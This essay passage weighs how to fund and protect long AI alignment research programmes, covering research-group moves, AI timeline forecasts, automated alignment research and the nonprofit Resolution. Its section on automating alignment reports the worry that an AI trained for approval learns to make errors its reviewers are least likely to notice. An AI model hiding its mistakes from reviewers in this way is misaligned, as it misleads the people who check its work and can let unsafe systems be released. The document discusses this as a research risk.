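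The risk is greater when the results are unpublished. At the Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg led a programme on what a spacefaring civilisation could eventually achieve. When the institute closed, most of the programme's results were in a book he had not yet published.

### The price of a move

These four moves had very different effects on staff:

| Move | What happened to the staff | What covered the gap |
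|---|---|---|
| seL4 group into CSIRO, about 2016 | The core team lost more than a quarter of its members in a year | Nothing, because CSIRO had taken the reserves |
| seL4 group to UNSW, 2021 | The group had already lost more than half its people, and more left during the move | Six months of university funding |
| GovAI out of Oxford, 2021 | The director took another job but stayed involved | Philanthropic grants and a fiscal sponsor |
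| Agent foundations out of MIRI, 2024 | The whole team lost its employer | Individual grant applications |

The losses at CSIRO give a reasonable range for a move that goes badly. They came partly from bad management, so the losses from other moves need not be as large.

Suppose a team loses a fraction $f$ of its staff, takes $v$ years to replace them, and then needs $t$ years to train the replacements. If a newcomer's usefulness rises steadily from nothing to that of the person who left, the move costs the team

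$$f\left(v + \frac{t}{2}\right)$$

years of work. With six months to hire and two years to train, a team that loses a quarter of its people loses four and a half months. A team that loses half loses nine months, and one that has to start again loses eighteen.

Over ten years, three moves that each cost a quarter of the staff would use up about 13.5 months, which many programmes could tolerate. If newcomers are as likely to leave as everyone else, 42% of the original team would remain at the end. Losing half the staff each time would use up 27 months and leave one in eight of the original team. The team might then be as large as before but have very few people who remember why it chose its approach.

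The formula leaves out the leader's time. Six months after CSIRO's announcement, Heiser was working 60 hours a week, mostly to repair the damage. The formula also counts everyone who leaves as lost to the programme, which overstates the loss for seL4. In the past, most people who left Heiser's group stopped working on the software, but after 2021 many found jobs with other organisations that paid them to continue. A small field such as agent foundations has few employers like that.

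Bridging money can save more than it costs. At £140,000 per person per year, keeping a team of 20 together for six months costs £1.4 million. If the team would otherwise break up and half of it stays because of the bridge, the formula gives a saving of 15 person-years, worth £2.1 million. The staff also do six months of useful work. But the funder has to believe that new money will arrive. UNSW could be fairly confident of this because Heiser had raised millions of dollars a year for a long time. Someone bridging the agent foundations team would have had much less evidence for it.

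Grant terms can make it easier for a programme to move. The researchers might have kept the Air Force money if the agreement had let them take the grant to UNSW. By contrast, the grants that the government pays directly under Britain's Alignment Project end if the lead researcher changes university. A team can also keep its savings outside its host, perhaps with a fiscal sponsor, so that it cannot lose them in a merger.

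Moves within the same university may be the least disruptive. Sandberg reports that the Future of Humanity Institute's research on jobs at risk from automation continued in another Oxford programme, and that its work on systemic risk in insurance passed to a collaboration with another Oxford institute.

### Work that died between homes

All these examples are easy to find because someone was left to write about them. If 100 teams each have a 60% chance of surviving a move, about 22 will survive three moves. Anyone who spoke only to those 22 might conclude moving is quite safe.

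The seL4 group survived losing its home at CSIRO, but it lost part of its research. One partner had already paid most of the cost of a project worth several million dollars. The project was running late because so many staff had left. That partner ended its contract, while the group's other projects moved to UNSW.

A legal informatics team, which applied computing to law, closed at the same time as Heiser's group. *Dishonest and Contradictory* says that Data61's chief scientist had reviewed Data61's research about four years earlier and rated both teams among its six best. The review is useful because it picked out these groups before anyone knew which would last. Heiser says that little remained of the six at Data61 by 2021, because their best people had left or managers had abolished the teams.

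If Heiser's group was the only one to rebuild elsewhere, one in six survived. The share may be higher, since he was writing about what remained at Data61 and some of the other groups may also have continued elsewhere. He was also inclined to judge his former employer harshly. But a high scientific rating evidently did not protect these teams from losing their place at Data61.

A programme can lose a commercial home too. In 2006 the Australian researchers founded Open Kernel Labs, a company whose technology went into about two billion mobile devices. InnovationAus' *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped* reports that General Dynamics, an American defence company, bought Open Kernel Labs in 2012 and that its Australian office has since closed. The group released seL4 under an open-source licence two years after the sale, so other organisations could keep working on it when CSIRO withdrew.

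## Is ten years of protection worth buying if advanced AI may arrive sooner?

A ten-year programme that starts in 2027 and survives every renewal, move and change of leader will produce its main result in about 2037. By then, AI companies may already have built the systems its researchers hoped to make safe. No way of housing the research removes this risk, and a very protective one could do harm by keeping able people on a slow problem while urgent work is short of staff.

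### Forecasts from 2027 to 2098

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the AI 2027 scenario, predicts some of the earliest dates for advanced AI. In April 2026 its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave even odds that an "automated coder" would exist by mid-2028. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) counts one as existing once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's colleague Brendan Halstead was more cautious in the group's August update, giving a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

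In November the group shortened its timelines considerably. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This means AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

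Their main new evidence came from METR, which had spent 11 weeks investigating how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

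Other groups expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) much later. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026, before METR's investigation. Their median date for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, was 2050. The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a top-10% professional at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times the human cost (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*).

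The wording of a question can also change forecasts by decades. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The date was 2098 when the question asked about automating every occupation. AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap.

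| Forecasters | When they answered | Milestone | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| AI Impacts' respondents | December 2024 | Every task | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts' respondents | December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 |

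A research funder needs to know the last date when a result could still change how companies build advanced AI, and none of these dates is quite that. The deadline could come before any of the milestones, because companies need time to adopt a new method. It could also come later if governments or companies slow development. Anthropic's chief executive has called for a voluntary slowdown, with support from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump oppose it.

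The recent record favours people with short timelines. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone, himself included, had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. The leaders of AI companies were the only group that mostly overestimated it, and they did so by a small margin.

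The best case against the shortest forecasts comes from data on AI at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends suggest. He also finds that the gap widened between June and October 2026. Naam and Todd could both be right if AI has improved faster than people expected but still struggles with messy work. Choosing which theorem to prove is messy work, so in that case a theory programme would have more time but less help from AI.

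### What a late result is worth

Suppose a three-year programme has an 80% chance of finishing before advanced AI arrives and a ten-year programme has a 30% chance. If neither is worth anything until it finishes, the two are equally good choices when the ten-year result is worth $0.8/0.3$, or about 2.7, times as much as the three-year result.

Unfinished research usually has some value, though. If the long programme has a chance $p$ of finishing in time, and keeps a share $s$ of its value otherwise, its expected value as a fraction of the full value is

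$$p + (1-p)s.$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $s = 0.3$, this comes to 0.51, and the factor falls to $0.8/0.51$, or about 1.6. The factor is 1.7 if the short programme's unfinished work also keeps 30% of its value.

The long programme is harder to justify once cost is considered, because the same team could run three short programmes in nine years. If the yearly risk of reaching the deadline stays constant after year three, the short programmes would have 80%, 53% and 35% chances of finishing in time, so the team would finish about 1.67 of them on average. To match that, a ten-year result would have to be worth 5.6 times as much as a short one, or 3.3 times as much if an unfinished long programme keeps 30% of its value. A funder might still accept that for a theory that no series of small results could replace.

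These figures each assume one forecast of the deadline, but a funder who takes forecasters' disagreement seriously should give some weight to several. Suppose the deadline has the same chance of arriving each year, given that it has not arrived already. If there are even odds that it arrives within $m$ years, the chance of having at least $t$ years is $2^{-t/m}$. The table combines a forecast of one year with a forecast of 24 years, which roughly match the AI Futures Project's latest date and the Forecasting Research Institute's. It ignores cost and the chance that the research fails.

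| Weight on the one-year forecast | Chance of having three years | Chance of having ten years | How much more the ten-year result must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5% | 0.1% | 128 times |
| 90% | 20% | 7.6% | 2.7 times |
| 50% | 52% | 38% | 1.4 times |
| 0% | 92% | 75% | 1.2 times |

A 10% weight on the longer forecast is enough to reduce the factor from 128 to 2.7. Almost all of the ten-year programme's chance of success then comes from the possibility that the longer forecast is right, as does nearly half of the three-year programme's.

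A six-month project is a more serious alternative. With the same 90% weight on the short forecast, it has a 73% chance of finishing in time, nearly ten times the ten-year programme's. Someone who expects advanced AI very soon should therefore compare long research with work that could help within months, such as testing the next model or campaigning for a slowdown. Gillen himself generally ranks slowing the race above agent foundations.

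The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that, but also if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. A single research team can rarely avoid both mistakes, but a funder with many grants can, by putting most of its money into work that will be useful soon and some into work that will be useful only if there is more time.

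### Who else would do the work?

The case for reserving some money for long-running research is stronger if nobody else will pay for it. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call set a high bar for conceptual work, and AI companies have a reason to prefer research that improves their next model. In *Sequent* (June 2026), Irving, Alex HT and colleagues wrote that no large alignment organisation focused on theory, and that safety research at AI companies had narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. They were founding a large theory organisation at the time, so they had an interest in making this argument.

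A neglected problem can still be a poor one to work on, and its neglect doesn't give researchers more time before advanced AI arrives. Long programmes also need people whom other projects could use. Irving and his colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of experienced researchers limits how much money the field can use, and that their own hiring may worsen the shortage. The case for a long programme therefore depends partly on what its staff would otherwise do. A pure mathematician who would be mediocre at testing chatbots gives up less by working on agent foundations than an engineer who could find dangerous faults in next month's model would.

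### Handing an agenda to automated researchers

A ten-year programme might not need ten years of human work. If AI systems learn to do research in its fourth year, the team could hand over its open problems, provided the work had reached a point from which the AI systems could finish it. In the earlier example, if a good handover raised the value of unfinished work from 30% to 70%, the long programme's expected value would rise to 0.79. To justify choosing the long programme, its result would then need to be worth only about as much as the short programme's.

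AI systems can already do some AI safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten known faults in AI models. But public benchmarks or automated auditing tools could measure all of these faults, and the results may not carry over to open-ended research.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why the open-ended part is much harder. The paper calls a task crisp if experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is correct, as they can with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if it has no clear standard of success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically judge badly, such as deciding which research directions deserve more effort.

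An AI system trained to win human approval may learn to make the mistakes that its reviewers are least likely to notice. Some of its errors may also be unlike those a human researcher would make. Later experiments would eventually expose the problem in most sciences, but in alignment, a company might release a dangerous system based on a flawed safety assessment before anyone found the flaw.

Using more AI reviewers may not help much. If three reviewers each miss a serious error 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if the reviewers are copies of one model and share its blind spots, they could all miss it 20% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the same problem in the research itself, because a thousand results from one model may share a single mistaken assumption.

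*Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives some reason for optimism. It points out that research on making AI more capable also involves work that is hard to judge, so AI companies have a strong commercial reason to find ways of judging it. But some alignment research may be even harder to evaluate than work in other fields, and a solution could come too late to help.

Formal verification seems much easier to hand over to AI than agent foundations, because a small program can check each proof, though people still have to check the specification. In agent foundations, an AI system could produce a hundred correct theorems about a definition of agency that turns out to be useless. Bowkis and colleagues compare the human role in a late stage of automation to that of a funding body evaluating the results of a grant. Funders already struggle to judge theoretical work when people produce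 it at human speed.

The handover argument therefore supports funding the early, conceptual part of a long programme, because automated researchers will need good definitions and a way to recognise a good answer. It is a weaker reason to promise ten years of salaries to people working on proofs that AI may soon produce cheaply.

### Resolution's attempt to go faster

Resolution, the nonprofit that now employs Gillen's team, is trying to compress long research in this way. It launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founders came from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to neural networks. One founder, Daniel Murfet, gave up a tenured post in mathematics to work on alignment. The founders want 40 to 80 staff within two years.

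Resolution is looking for reasons to believe that an AI system that behaves well in tests will also behave well where nobody can test it. One approach is to prove that a training method becomes safe enough as the amount of training grows. The proofs would rely on assumptions that real neural networks do not fully satisfy, so researchers would adjust real training to match those assumptions as closely as they can. Resolution expects any single approach to fail, and hopes that partial success in one will make up for what another lacks. It thinks some ideas from agent foundations could improve existing AI systems well before the theory is complete.

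At Resolution, AI agents are supposed to do much of the mathematics and experimentation, while experienced researchers choose the problems. Each idea must be supported by both a proof and an experiment, which gives the team two ways to catch errors. Even so, Resolution is not confident that automation will work in time. Two of its founders, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, wrote with Bowkis and others about how such automation could fail.

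How much time automation can save depends on the part it cannot speed up. If a programme would take $T$ years by hand, judgement accounts for a share $j$ of that time, and AI does everything else $k$ times faster, the programme takes

$$T\left(j + \frac{1-j}{k}\right)$$

years. With $k = 10$, a ten-year programme takes 2.8 years if judgement accounts for 20% of the work, but 4.6 years if it accounts for 40%. Even infinitely fast proofs and experiments would leave four years of judgement in the second case.

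Anthropic's experience suggests a similar limit. Staff using its most capable internal model told METR that it made them around 12 times as productive on average, while the company's overall progress was about twice as fast as before. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first comes from informal polls and interviews about a recent model and the second covers a whole year. But even at 1.9 times the speed throughout, a ten-year programme would take more than five years.

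AI companies can also use the same tools to build advanced AI sooner. If automation halves both the time a safety programme needs and the time until advanced AI arrives, the programme gains nothing. Automation may well help the companies more, because progress in making AI more capable is usually easier to measure than progress in making it safer, as Bowkis and colleagues note.

Resolution has the money to try. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. The grant process took six weeks from the first conversation. At $350,000 per person per year, the figure used earlier for a focused research organization, $108 million would pay for 60 people for about five years. It may not last that long, because Resolution pays well above nonprofit norms and plans to spend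 heavily on AI. Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now, so Resolution has no other source of money if that funder changes its mind.

At Resolution, a few research directors will have substantial control over their own subjects, teams and hiring, but all will report to Irving. This gives slow research some protection, though its survival may still depend, as at MIRI, on leaders who believe in it. Resolution's founders chose not to join an AI company partly because urgent work there tends to crowd out everything else, and they admit that this could happen at Resolution too.

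In *Import AI 461*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) welcomes the new organisation. He thinks groups like this improve the chances of finding better alignment methods and are independent enough to raise the alarm about companies like his own.

### When should a long programme stop?

Since nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, a funder that commits to ten years needs some way to change its plans. It can review the programme on fixed dates, agree in advance on events that will trigger a review, or hold money in reserve to pay staff while the work winds down.

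Fixed review dates protect a team from sudden changes of fashion, because a funder cannot call a review just after an alarming news story. They work best when there are few of them. If each review has a 10% chance of wrongly ending a good programme, 39% of good programmes would survive nine yearly reviews, and 81% would survive two. The Howard Hughes results suggest that the first review with power to end a programme should not come much before the fifth year. The weakness is that a team whose main idea fails in its second year could spend three more years on it.

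An agreed trigger can catch that failure earlier. It might be a proof that an agent foundations programme's central definition leads to a contradiction, or a rival tool that handles a verification programme's own test cases. A team could also keep a private list of its open problems and review its plan when a commercial model solves, say, a third of them. ARIA redirected Safeguarded AI for much the same reason, but it had not told applicants in advance what would lead it to change course.

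Forecasts are bad triggers for ending a programme. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 largely because of one report, and nobody outside METR and Anthropic can examine most of its key evidence. A grant tied to that number could have ended a ten-year programme within days, and a longer forecast the next spring would not have brought the team back. After a sharp change in forecasts, a funder could instead require the team to spend a month writing down its open problems, its failed approaches and the tests a good answer must pass. Automated researchers will have this record to work from if the short forecast is right. Otherwise, the team will have lost a month, but new recruits will have a better introduction to the subject.

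Triggers need careful wording, because a funder could use a vague one, such as "a major change in the field", to stop anything. Because it is also hard to foresee every way a theory can fail, a trigger should lead to a prompt review by people who understand the work and have the power to change the plan or end it. If the researchers help write the triggers, a later decision to stop will be partly their own.

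Resolution's extra $52 million is a public example of a funder agreeing conditions in advance, though these conditions determine whether Resolution grows, not whether it closes. Resolution could miss its hiring target and still have the $108 million. The conditions concern staff and computing power, so a change in scientific fashion should not affect them directly. But meeting them would not show whether the research is working, and they give Resolution some reason to hire faster than it otherwise would.

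A reserve does more to protect staff than to protect the plan. For a programme spending £5 million a year, six months of wind-down money costs £2.5 million, or 5% of a ten-year budget, and a full year costs twice that. Staff who know they will have time to find new jobs have less reason to leave when they hear rumours of trouble, and their leader can admit that an idea has failed without putting them out of work the next month. The reserve also gives a team time to find another funder if the decision to stop was a mistake. It should be held outside the host's accounts, as the seL4 group learned at CSIRO.

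None of the three rules is enough alone. A reasonable agreement for a ten-year programme would have one full review in the fifth year, a few scientific triggers that could bring it forward, and a year of wind-down money that the funder could not take back. The funder could then end the programme before its fifth year if the underlying theory were disproved, but not just because the research had gone out of fashion. If the reviewers decide to stop, the team should spend the wind-down year finishing whatever is nearly done and writing up the rest for whoever tries next, whether another group of mathematicians or an AI system.
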